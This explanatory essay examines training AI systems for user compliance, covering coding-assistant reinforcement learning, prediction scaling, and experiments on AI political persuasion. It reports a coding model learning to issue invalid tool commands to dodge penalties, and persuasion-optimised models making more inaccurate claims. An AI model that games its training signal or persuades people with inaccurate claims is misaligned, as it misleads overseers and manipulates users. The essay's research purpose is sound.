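# Optimising AI systems for user compliance, and the feedback loop between adoption, prediction and persuasion

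## What does it mean to optimise an AI system for user compliance?

Optimising an AI system for user compliance means training it to make the suggestions that its users are most likely to act on. A suggestion might be a product on a shopping site, the next line of code in a programming tool, or a chatbot's advice on whether to leave a job. Here, "compliance" always refers to users acting on the system's suggestions, although writers on AI often use the word for a system that obeys its user or developer.

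Compliance is the fraction of a system's suggestions that people act on. Software can log it automatically, and it may partly reflect quality, since people tend to ignore advice they find useless. But a log of accepted suggestions does not distinguish those that helped people from those that matched what they were about to do anyway or left them worse off.

### Compliance, influence and welfare

Influence is the change in behaviour that a suggestion causes. It is measured as the share of people who act when they receive the suggestion minus the share who would have acted without it. Compliance can be much higher than influence. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) gives the example of a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon, sees a hat among the recommendations and clicks on it. The click counts as a success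 for the recommender, though someone shopping for winter clothes might well have searched for a hat next.

To estimate how often this happens, they examined nine months of browsing records from 2.1 million people. They found more than 4,000 products whose traffic suddenly jumped while direct traffic to the products recommended alongside them stayed flat. Since demand for the recommended product had not changed, they could attribute the extra clicks to the recommendation. They concluded that at least 75% of the visits from recommendations would probably have happened anyway. The records date from 2013 and 2014 and the estimate covers one type of recommendation on one site, so the figure should not be applied to chatbots. The study does show that counting clicks can greatly overstate a recommender's effect.

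Marketing analysts approach the same problem with uplift modelling, a family of statistical methods that estimate how much an intervention, such as an advert or a coupon, changes each individual's behaviour. *Fairness Evaluation for Uplift Modeling in the Absence of Ground Truth* (2024) describes the usual four groups of customers. "Sure things" buy with or without the intervention, "persuadables" buy only with it, "lost causes" never buy, and "do-not-disturbs" buy only without it. In these terms, compliance is the sure things plus the persuadables, and influence is the persuadables minus the do-not-disturbs. Recommendation systems widely use uplift models, according to *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025). This suggests that some companies already aim at influence and not just compliance.

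Neither number measures whether the user is better off. Welfare means how well the user's life goes, by the user's own considered judgement or by measured outcomes. A user's clicks, ratings and other behaviour are evidence about welfare, but sometimes poor evidence. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) describe a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest wants more may be wrong, because the guest may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. They argue that an online platform can make the same mistake even if its only aim is to make users happy, because it treats what people do as a record of what they want.

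Compliance is easy to confuse with engagement and approval. Engagement is how much and how often a person uses the system. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) cites Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that Microsoft first developed. Its designers optimised it for the number of conversational turns in a session and reported an average of 23, compared with nine for text conversations between humans. A user could chat for 23 turns without following any advice. Approval is a user's immediate rating of a response, such as a thumbs-up, and people can approve of an answer without acting on it.

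Developers' accounts of their aims can mix several of these quantities. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, which is close to welfare. It also pays attention to whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which is engagement. OpenAI argues for watching both because people come back to a useful product, but people also come back to products that aren't good for them.

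### Training targets and proxies

A training target is the quantity that a training procedure is designed to increase. In reinforcement learning, the developer assigns a number, the reward, to each action the system takes. The system tries varied actions, and the procedure adjusts the system's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, so that high-reward actions become more frequent and low-reward actions rarer. If a user's behaviour leads to a reward, the procedure responds only to the size of that reward, regardless of why the user behaved that way.

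Cursor, a code editor, provides an unusually clear case of compliance as a target. Its Tab feature predicts the programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains with two colleagues how the company trains it. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, then showing the suggestion earns on average

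0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

which is positive only when *p* is above 25%. A policy that maximises this reward will therefore show a suggestion when it has better than a one-in-four chance of acceptance, and otherwise show nothing. The reward that Cursor actually uses is more complicated and takes account of the suggestion's size, among other things.

The method requires fresh reactions to the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't reliably show how to adjust it. So Cursor keeps releasing new versions to its users. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, and releasing a version and collecting data on it takes between an hour and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If that 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the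 same, the total number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). So compliance could have risen simply because the model stopped showing suggestions that programmers would have rejected, without getting any better at changing anyone's mind.

Why would a developer train on acceptance at all, and not on the benefit to the programmer? Usually because the benefit is too hard to measure. The developer then falls back on a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing they want. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *When to Show a Suggestion?*, worked through the problem for GitHub Copilot, another programming assistant. They defined the utility of a suggestion as the time it saves:

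utility = expected time to write the code without the suggestion − expected time when the suggestion appears − expected time spent waiting for it

The middle term includes reading the suggestion and then either editing it or rejecting it and writing the code by hand. Their best estimator for reading time explained only 13% of the variation, and they judged editing and writing times even harder to estimate. They instead estimated the probability that a programmer would accept a suggestion, using records from 535 programmers at Microsoft who had seen about 169,000 suggestions and accepted roughly one in five.

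The proxy works tolerably well for deciding when to show nothing. Under fairly mild assumptions, a suggestion with a low enough chance of acceptance takes more time than it saves. Mozannar and colleagues also tested the proxy for choosing which suggestion to show. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and ranked the fragments by predicted acceptance. When the model was given at least the first line of the solution, the top-ranked fragment came from the first fifth of the solution in over 60 of the problems, and in at least 40 it was a single token (one word or symbol). A short fragment is more likely to be correct, and therefore accepted, but it saves the programmer very little. They point out that their model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may already have been short, and that the bias did not appear when the model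 was given only a description of the problem. Still, this is the pattern that Goodhart's law describes, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Developers can pick a better proxy. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, covers Composer, a Cursor model that makes larger edits. It reports on whether an edit stays in the programmer's code and whether the user sends a dissatisfied follow-up message. An edit that stays is stronger evidence of usefulness than a keypress. But the training signal the team built from user responses also had flaws. At first, the team discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid command to a software tool. The model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts were never penalised. The team fixed this by counting invalid commands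 as failures.

Outside programming, compliance is recorded in other ways. Online shops count completed purchases. *Estimating the Effect of Timing on Coupon Effectiveness* (2026), for instance, uses a "buyer conversion rate", the probability that a user buys, and an uplift model to estimate how much the coupon adds to that probability. People act on advice about health, money or relationships away from the screen, so researchers have to ask them later whether they followed it, as in the trial of AI advice. Unlike logged purchases, these answers depend on people's memory and candour.

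### Three suggestions and three targets

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of target matters. Suppose a system can make one of three suggestions to a group of users, and a suggestion affects the welfare only of the people who act because of it.

| Suggestion | Act when they receive it | Would have acted anyway | Influence | Welfare change per extra person who acts | Average welfare change per user |
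|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 99% | 0 points | none | 0 |
| B | 80% | 20% | 60 points | −2 | −1.2 |
| C | 40% | 10% | 30 points | +5 | +1.5 |

A system that maximises compliance picks A, which changes nothing. A system that maximises influence picks B, which leads 60 in every 100 people to do something that harms them (0.6 × −2 = −1.2). Only a system that maximises welfare picks C, which has the lowest compliance of the three but leads 30 in every 100 people to do something that benefits them (0.3 × 5 = +1.5).

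Option A scores highest on the compliance target here, and it is harmless. It might even be useful in practice, since a correct completion saves a programmer from typing a line they were going to type anyway. The problem arises when nothing like A is available, because B then scores higher than C. So a system that learns from compliance may succeed mostly by predicting people or mostly by persuading them, depending partly on the options it has to choose from.

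The columns also differ in how hard they are to fill in. The developer can read the first from the log. The second requires an experiment that withholds the suggestion from some users at random, or a substitute of the kind Sharma and colleagues found. For the welfare columns, someone has to find out later how people fared.

Reinforcement learning can use any reward a developer can compute, so it doesn't have to reward compliance. Harvard's engineering school describes a system, developed by a team led by the computer scientist Zana Buçinca, that decides how, and how much, to help a person with a task. The team aimed to improve the joint performance of human and AI rather than simply win the person's agreement. In experiments with more than 1,000 participants, the school reports, the system improved joint performance more than the other types of AI support in current use.

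### Where the worry comes from

Concern about software that learns to influence people predates chatbots. Greene and Shmueli (2020), in *Beyond Our Behavior*, link it to designers such as BJ Fogg and Nir Eyal, who wrote candidly about products as "persuasive technologies" and about getting users "hooked". They also discuss "dark patterns", interfaces that use knowledge of human behaviour to trick people into doing things that are not in their interest. Recommender systems automated part of this work. Platforms chose measures such as click-through, engagement or conversion, largely for business reasons, and algorithms searched for whatever raised them.

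Writers on AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, then asked what would happen as the systems improved. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, expected progress to be slow and gradual, and defences to improve too. Burtell and Woodside were more alarmed, and expected access to personal data to become a larger source of persuasive power. They also suggested that a recommender might improve its scores by making its users easier to predict, but conceded that nobody had established whether this happens.

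Persuasion here means any change of belief or action caused by communication. Manipulation is persuasion that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) draws a similar line between offering sound reasons and exploiting biases, but acknowledges that the line is hard to hold in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite the health benefits of exercise and shame a client about their body in the same session. The paper also notes that people seek out persuasion when they want to lose weight or learn a skill. A more persuasive system is therefore not automatically worse for its users.

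Taken together, these concerns suggest a feedback loop, which is easier to assess as a chain of separate claims:

1. More users give the developer more data on how people respond to suggestions.
2. More data improves the system's predictions of what people will do.
3. Better predictions make the system's suggestions more persuasive.
4. More effective suggestions bring in more users.

Any of these can hold without the next. A developer may collect far more data than it can learn from. A system may use better predictions only to determine when to show nothing, as with Tab. People may also abandon a product that pressures them. Jackson and colleagues present a 10- to 100-fold increase in the use of coding models as an opportunity to extract more training signal. This is evidence of intent at the start of the chain, but it falls far short of showing that the whole loop operates, let alone that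 it speeds up.

The claim that training may not target the user's welfare doesn't depend on any of the four. If the target were welfare, a strong loop would bring better advice to more people. A product trained for compliance can steer its users towards suggestion B even if it has only a few thousand of them and isn't growing.

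## How does data from more users improve predictions of what people will do?

Across-user learning pools data from many users to improve a system's predictions for everyone. Within-user learning uses one person's history to improve predictions for that person.

Search engines can learn both across users and within users. In across-user learning, the engine logs which results people click for a query and moves the popular ones up the page, so someone who types that query for the first time benefits from other people's clicks. In within-user learning, the engine uses a person's own history. If someone who looks up baseball scores every morning types "cardinals", the engine could rank the St. Louis team above the birds.

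Growth in the number of users, where the feedback loop starts, improves predictions mainly through across-user learning. New users add to the pooled data straight away but have no history yet, and existing users build up history whether or not anyone new joins. Pooled data and individual history also work together. In collaborative filtering, a common method in recommender systems, the software uses a person's history to find past users in the pooled data who made similar choices, then recommends what those users went on to choose.

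### The learning curve

Prediction error usually falls quickly with the first data and slowly after that. The standard formula is

error = floor + *a*·*n*^(−α)

Here *n* is the number of observations, such as recorded clicks. The floor is the error that remains however much data of the same kind the developer collects. The rest is the reducible error, which equals *a* when *n* is 1 and shrinks as *n* grows, at a rate set by the exponent α (alpha). If each user supplies about the same number of observations, ten times as many users multiplies *n* by 10 and the reducible error by 10^(−α).

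*Understanding Scaling Laws for Recommendation Models* (Ardalani, Wu and colleagues, 2022) fitted this curve to Meta models that predict whether a person will click on an item, and found an α of 0.09 to 0.12. Language models learn faster from additional text. *Optimizing Sequential Recommendation Models with Scaling Laws and Approximate Entropy* (2024) quotes an α of 0.28 for Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model. The table applies both exponents to an invented system that starts with an error of 30%, including a floor of 20 points.

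| Number of users | Error if α = 0.1 | Error if α = 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting number | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 times as many | 27.9% | 25.2% |
| 100 times as many | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| 1,000 times as many | 25.0% | 21.4% |

A tenfold rise in users removes 21% of the reducible error with the smaller exponent and 48% with the larger one. Halving that error takes about a thousand times as many users with the smaller exponent and about 12 times as many with the larger one.

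The floor was also high at Meta, where Ardalani and colleagues measured a normalised loss, a score for how far the predicted probabilities were from what people did. They put the floor at about 0.98 and *a* at 0.07, so extra data could have removed at most about 7% of the loss. Still, the models kept improving as the data grew a thousandfold, whereas making them bigger barely helped.

These figures describe one family of models from 2022. *FuXi-α* (2025), which introduces a newer recommender, notes that scaling up has not always helped recommenders, and that generative ones gain more from extra computing power than the type Meta studied. The shape of the curve has held up better than the exact numbers, and *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) still assumes that a recommender's loss falls as a power of the amount of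 training data.

### What a search engine gains from more users

Companies with more users often also have more money and better engineers, so comparing large and small companies doesn't isolate the effect of data. Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, avoided this problem by working with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries at 12 levels of user data, from 0.1% to 100% of its click records. It didn't personalise the results, so the experiment tested only across-user learning. Human assessors who didn't know where the results came from rated a sample of them on a seven-point scale.

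The benefit of more data depended on how common the query was. For the most popular 5% of queries, the quality of search results stopped improving once Cliqz used about 20% of its data. For the rest, quality was much lower and still rising when Cliqz used all of its data. People typed each of these rarer queries only about once a week on average, but together these queries made up 74% of searches.

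The assessors also rated results from Google and Bing for the same queries. On popular queries, the three engines did about equally well. On rare ones, Cliqz fell well behind, while Google's quality dropped only slightly. So a small company's algorithm could match Google's where it had enough data. The experiment shows that data accounts for at least part of the gap, though this comparison can't rule out that Google's algorithm is also better at rare queries. Klein and colleagues leave open whether Cliqz could have caught up, and the company announced its closure soon afterwards.

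Their method probably understates the value of data, because they scaled every click count down in proportion and didn't retrain the algorithm on the smaller dataset. A page with 1,000 clicks kept exactly ten at the 1% level, when a real 1% sample would have been noisier. A trial in China by Lei, Chen and Sen, which they cite, is consistent with this. When a search engine lost access to data from the market leader, clicks on its search suggestions fell by 4.6%.

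The Cliqz result suggests that a large system has many learning curves, one for each kind of situation. Data from new users adds little where the curve has already flattened and helps mainly with uncommon cases, which may be most of what the system handles. A chatbot that gives personal advice probably handles even more uncommon cases than a search engine, because people describe their circumstances at length and few describe the same ones. However, nobody has run the equivalent experiment on a chatbot.

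### More users or more about each user?

Schaefer and Sapi (2019), in *Data Network Effects*, studied how the two kinds of learning interact, using 32 days of Yahoo search logs from 2010 that covered about 80 million searches by 29 million users. They counted a search as successful if the user's last click was on the top result, and compared queries whose searchers had longer histories with those whose searchers had shorter ones.

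The search engine learned faster on queries whose searchers had longer histories. Among queries that began with a 25% success rate and received 10,000 searches during the month, success rose by about 8 percentage points where searchers had long histories and by about 4.8 where they had short ones. Schaefer and Sapi explain that when the engine has more data about the people who clicked, it can work out which of them resemble the next searcher, so it learns more from each click.

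This evidence is weaker than the Cliqz experiment because nobody assigned histories at random. Frequent users may search for different things that are easier for the engine to learn. The histories were also short because the logs were a random sample, with dividing lines at averages of 4.8 and 2.8 searches per user. Schaefer and Sapi acknowledge a study by Chiou and Tucker that found no sign of results getting worse when search engines kept personal data for less time. They also cite work by Bajari and colleagues on Amazon's sales forecasts, which improved as Amazon observed a product for longer but not noticeably as it added more products from the same category. Pooling data therefore helps only if the pooled cases are informative about one another.

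Colla Rizzi (2025), in *A Theory of the Value of Data in Prediction*, offers a mathematical account of when more users and more knowledge about each user reinforce each other. In the simplest version, a company predicts an outcome from one fact about each person. Let *S* be the share of the variation in the outcome that this fact could explain if the company understood the relationship perfectly, and *n* the number of people in its training data. The share of the variation that the company can actually predict is then

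*S* / (1 + (1/*S* − 1)/*n*)

As *n* grows, the bottom of the fraction approaches 1, so the whole expression approaches *S*. Data from more people helps the company use what it knows about each person, but it can't raise the result above *S*. Only better information about each person raises *S*.

If *S* is 10%, going from 10 people to 20 adds 1.6 percentage points to what the company can predict. If *S* is 20%, the same step adds 2.4 points, so extra people add more when the company knows more about each person. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 adds only 0.044 points when *S* is 10% and slightly less, 0.040, when it is 20%. By then the company has already learned the relationship, and it learns this faster when it has better information about each person. Economists would call the two kinds of information complements when data is scarce and substitutes when it is plentiful.

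In this one-fact model, the turning point comes at 171 people when *S* is 10%. A platform with millions of users passed it long ago for anything common. But a query that the platform receives once a week would take over three years to reach 171 searches, so for rare cases even a large platform may still be in the range where both kinds of data reinforce each other. That would fit the Yahoo result, although the theory doesn't prove that matching caused it.

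### Predicting what people do and predicting how they respond

To change behaviour, a developer needs to predict how a suggestion will affect what a person does, not only what the person will do. But a log can only record what someone did with the suggestion or without it, never both at the same moment. Comparing people who saw a suggestion with people who didn't can mislead, because a system trained for compliance shows its suggestions to people who are likely to act, and they would have acted more often than the others anyway. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by using chance alone to decide who receives the suggestion. The two groups are then alike on average, so any difference in what they do afterwards comes from the suggestion or from luck.

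Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) show in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* how much the distinction can matter. They analysed two trials at the City University of New York, one with 25,167 students and one with 40,638. A random group received texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications. The reminders raised the share who filed by the deadline from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. Athey and her colleagues then asked which students a college should contact if it couldn't contact everyone.

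The reminders worked better on students with a middling or high chance of filing, who may have needed only a small push, than on those least likely to file. Organisations often target the least likely group, but doing so worked very poorly here. Under the best policy, contacting half of the students achieved about 75% of the benefit of contacting all of them.

Predictions of behaviour were still useful. Direct estimates of how each student would respond to a reminder were noisy, and Athey and colleagues got better results by first predicting who would file without one and then using the experiment to measure how the reminder's effect varied with that prediction. A company with good behavioural predictions could therefore learn more from each experiment. It would still need to run the experiment, because no one could tell from the earlier records that the students least likely to file were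 the wrong ones to target.

According to *Causal Ordering Without Effect Estimation* (2022), advertisers often choose whom to target by predicting who will buy rather than by estimating the advert's effect. One advantage is that this works for new messages, which have no experimental results to learn from.

### How many users a test needs

In a simple randomised test, half the users receive a suggestion and half don't. Each half is called an arm. Chance alone will produce some difference between the arms, so a test can only detect effects that stand out from it. If a share *p* of people would act anyway and each arm has *n* users, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect is about

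2.8 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

The 2.8 comes from two conventions. A 5% significance level means that a suggestion with no effect will appear to have one in 5% of tests, and 80% power means that the test will catch a real effect of this size four times out of five. With a base rate of 5%, the formula gives:

| Users per arm | Smallest difference detected | As a share of the base rate |
|---|---|---|
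| 10,000 | 0.9 percentage points | 17% |
| 1 million | 0.09 percentage points | 1.7% |
| 100 million | 0.009 percentage points | 0.17% |

A hundredfold rise in users makes the test ten times as sensitive. A tenfold rise cuts the smallest difference it can detect by 68%, whereas ten times as much data cuts the click-prediction models' reducible error by only 21% when α is 0.1. The clearest advantage of a very large user base may therefore be in measuring small influences rather than in predicting what people will do.

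An effect of 0.009 percentage points is only about nine extra people in every 100,000. But a company with 200 million users could split them across 10,000 tests, with 10,000 users in each arm, instead of running one large test. It could try a different wording in each and keep the ones that work. It would need to retest the wordings that seemed to work, since about 500 of the 10,000 would pass the 5% significance threshold even if no wording had any effect.

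Personalisation requires even more data. To learn whether a suggestion works better on one half of the users than on the other, the company must compare two effects, each estimated from half the sample. The smallest difference it can detect between them is twice the figure in the table, so the company needs four times as many users for the same precision. Dividing people into narrower groups further increases the number of users needed.

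### Where prediction stops improving

Some error remains however much data a developer collects. The best-known demonstration is the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017. Researchers had interviewed more than 4,200 American families repeatedly from a child's birth, and the organisers asked teams to predict six outcomes at age 15, such as school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that all 160 submitted models predicted poorly. The best explained only about 20% of the variation in some outcomes, according to *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025).

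The same review reports that the teams' errors were very similar, which suggests that some people were hard to predict whatever the method. It also points to the long gap between collecting the data and measuring the outcomes, during which chance events went unrecorded.

In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) asked whether the organisers had happened to pick six difficult outcomes. They used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. Most outcomes were still not very predictable. Some were much more predictable than others, but even for those, the elaborate procedure usually did little better than a very simple one.

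Neither study shows what a company with millions of users could do. Cantrell and colleagues had more than 15,000 variables but only 2,121 families, so part of their error may come from having too few people. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023), for which 16 researchers interviewed 40 of the families, separates this learning error from irreducible error, which correspond roughly to the falling part of the learning curve and its floor. It is also far easier to predict whether a programmer will accept a line of code in the next few seconds than how a nine-year-old will be doing at 15. Predicting whether people will follow advice about jobs or relationships falls somewhere in between, because they may act on it months later, after events that the system has no record of.

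Behaviour also changes, so records of what people wanted two years ago may lead to wrong predictions today. The useful sample can therefore be much smaller than the archive, which favours a company with many users now over one with a long history of fewer users. A system's own predictions can also change behaviour.

More data tends to cancel out accidental clicks but not consistent distortions. People tend to click the top result first because it is at the top, and if a system treats every such click as a preference, more data will only reinforce the mistake. Schaefer and Sapi used the last click instead of the first for this reason. They couldn't tell whether several people were sharing one computer, in which case the logs combined their behaviour as if they were one user.

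### Can simulated people replace real users?

A language model is trained on a lot of text about how people behave. If it could simulate a particular person from a little information, a developer might not need data from millions of users to predict what that person will do. Researchers test this with "digital twins", language models that are given information about a real person and asked to answer questions as that person would.

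Early results looked good. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes interview-based twins that scored 0.83 on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. A score of 1 means the twin matched the person's answers as well as the person did when asked again. Twins given only demographic facts scored 0.74. But the interview-based twins scored only 0.66 on economic games.

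Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They created digital twins of people who had each answered more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. Accuracy measures how close a twin's answer came to the person's. A twin that misses by one point on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Correlation measures whether the twins put people in the right order, for example from least to most keen on a product.

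| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random answers, no model) | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Nearly all of the improvement over random guessing came from the general model, and 500 answers added almost nothing to accuracy beyond 14 demographic facts. The answers did help to rank people, which matters for deciding whom to target, but a correlation of 0.197 explains only about 4% of the variation between people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, gave similar results, though later models might not. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) likewise argues that richer descriptions don't make simulated people match real individuals.

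Even if a chatbot correctly guessed all 14 of those demographic facts from a few messages, it would only reach the third row of the table. Messages may also reveal things that better predict what a person will do next, such as their mood or immediate problem, but these studies didn't test that.

*The Frictionless Double*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who says they are not a researcher, argues that modelling a person will take less personal data as AI improves. It claims that stronger models can infer more about someone from general patterns in the population, so the traces people leave in ordinary software will be enough. The essay offers no measurements, and its main example is a model that imitates a person's writing, which is easier than predicting their decisions. Its argument also depends on knowing the population patterns. If those come from a company's own users,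 better models would reduce the need for long personal histories but not for many users.

There is some evidence that general knowledge doesn't replace data on users' choices. *Principled Synthetic Data Enables the First Scaling Laws for LLMs in Recommendation* (2026) trained language models on several kinds of data. The models had little to learn from more general text, but kept improving with more data on which items go together and what users had previously chosen. Larger models had almost the same error floor as smaller ones on this data, so the paper identifies the data's coverage as the bottleneck. The training data was synthetic, so the result doesn't show how many real users a developer would need data from.

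Simulated people seem least reliable at predicting how someone will respond to a suggestion, which is the prediction that matters most for influence. Peng and colleagues report that in an earlier test, simulated twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in humans. In their own studies, the twins showed a strong default effect, the tendency to stick with a preselected option, in a classic experiment that was probably in the model's training data. They didn't show it in a new experiment on the same effect. A developer with few users could draw on a general model's knowledge of common behaviour, but would still have to test a new suggestion on real people to find out whether it changes what they do.

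## Does better knowledge of users make an AI system more persuasive?

Data about people can make an AI system more persuasive in two ways. The system can adapt what it says to the person it is talking to (personalisation), or it can learn from records of what has changed many people's minds (across-user learning).

Public concern has focused on personalisation, especially since the claims that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had microtargeted voters in 2016. But Burtell and Woodside also drew attention to learning across users. They pointed out that an AI system can draft many replies and send the most persuasive one. They added that an AI health coach could adjust its messages using what it had learned from every earlier patient, possibly more patients than any doctor has seen.

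In the largest experiments since then, learning across users made weaker models considerably more persuasive, while personalisation added little. Neither made the strongest models much more persuasive.

### Learning from earlier conversations

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), tested both approaches on British adults. They counted 76,977 participants across three experiments, but many people took part more than once, and there were 42,357 separate individuals. Each participant rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations averaged about nine minutes.

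The persuasive effect is the difference between these participants' final ratings and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The same comparison defines influence, but for behaviour instead of opinions.

The researchers used conversations from the first experiment to make models more persuasive in the later ones. One method was supervised fine-tuning, in which they trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations. The other was reward modelling, which worked as follows:

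1. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict, from any point in a conversation, how far the person's opinion would move. This was the reward model.
2. In new conversations, the model talking to the participant drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and 20 in the last experiment.
3. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

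Imitation made no reliable difference. Reward modelling added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of two Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, but only 0.6 points to that of commercial models. It made the smaller Llama model at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

The researchers tested personalisation in three ways. In some conversations, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. The team also fine-tuned models on conversations paired with this information and nine other facts about the participant, such as age, party and trust in AI. Finally, they trained reward models to use all of this information when choosing a reply. Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point in any experiment.

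| Change | Points added | Effect without it | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward modelling, open models | 2.3 | 7.3 | 32% |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training (projected) | 1.6 | 10.6 | 15% |
| Reward modelling, commercial models | 0.6 | 9.8 | 6% |
| Personalisation, all methods | 0.4 | 8.5 | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues report that post-training, meaning any training after a model's initial training on text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. The averages in the table are lower. On the open models, learning from other people's reactions increased persuasiveness about five times as much as personalisation did, but on the commercial models the two gains are too close to tell apart.

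A formula for choosing the best of several drafts helps to explain why the gain varies. If the drafts' persuasiveness follows a bell curve, the average gain per reply is

gain = *r* × *m* × *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the drafts' persuasiveness, and *r* is the correlation between the reward model's scores and how persuasive the drafts really are. The number *m* depends only on how many drafts there are, and is 1.63 for 12 drafts and 1.87 for 20. Data from more users can improve *r*, but *r* cannot exceed 1. If the drafts are nearly identical, *s* is close to zero, and choosing the best one with even a perfect reward model adds almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that commercial models gained less because their developers had already trained them to answer consistently, which made their drafts more alike. The researchers also had the reward model compare only drafts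 that followed the same persuasive strategy, so a developer who let it choose between strategies might gain more.

The biggest difference they found between two models of the same size was 3.5 points, between the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. The models differed in OpenAI's own post-training, which outsiders can't inspect, so it's unclear whether any of the gain came from data on users.

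### Facts persuade more than tailored appeals

The researchers also gave each model one of eight instructions, chosen at random, on how to persuade. The most successful was to present facts and evidence. Two others, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing ties a position to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing starts by drawing out the listener's views. Both rely on attention to the individual, so they should have had an advantage if knowing the listener mattered most.

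Conversations with more checkable claims were more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per claim. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when instructed to use facts, and fewer than ten under the other instructions. Chatbots instructed not to use facts were far less persuasive, according to Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), a news report on this study and related experiments with American, Canadian and Polish voters.

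However, the number of claims doesn't fully explain what the reward model learned. In the open models, reward modelling added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.3 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. The 0.3 figure comes from comparing instructions and may not apply exactly to reward modelling, but the gap is wide. The reward model probably also learned which claims, or which ways of presenting them, were most persuasive.

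More persuasive models also tended to be less accurate. An automated fact-checker rated 81% of all claims as accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, it rated 62% as accurate when the model was instructed to use facts and 78% otherwise. Reward modelling reduced accuracy by about two percentage points in the open models. The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive, because a Llama model told to make up information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The researchers estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction, training and personalisation would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average. With those combinations, the AI made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of them were inaccurate.

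A developer can tell a model to use facts in one sentence, without knowing anything about the user. Establishing that this instruction works best took a large experiment, so the lesson did come from learning across users. But the result is now public, and a company with no users can apply it as easily as one with a billion. That weakens the link between having more users and being more persuasive, at least for general lessons like this one. A company's private data would still help with whatever else a reward model can learn.

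### AI against expert persuaders

If the amount of information matters most, AI should have an advantage over people, because it can write much faster. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested this in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions by text, without being told whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The researchers instructed the AI models to provide information, the approach that had worked best in 2025.

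| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters were skilled, had time to prepare and had an incentive to do well. All had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

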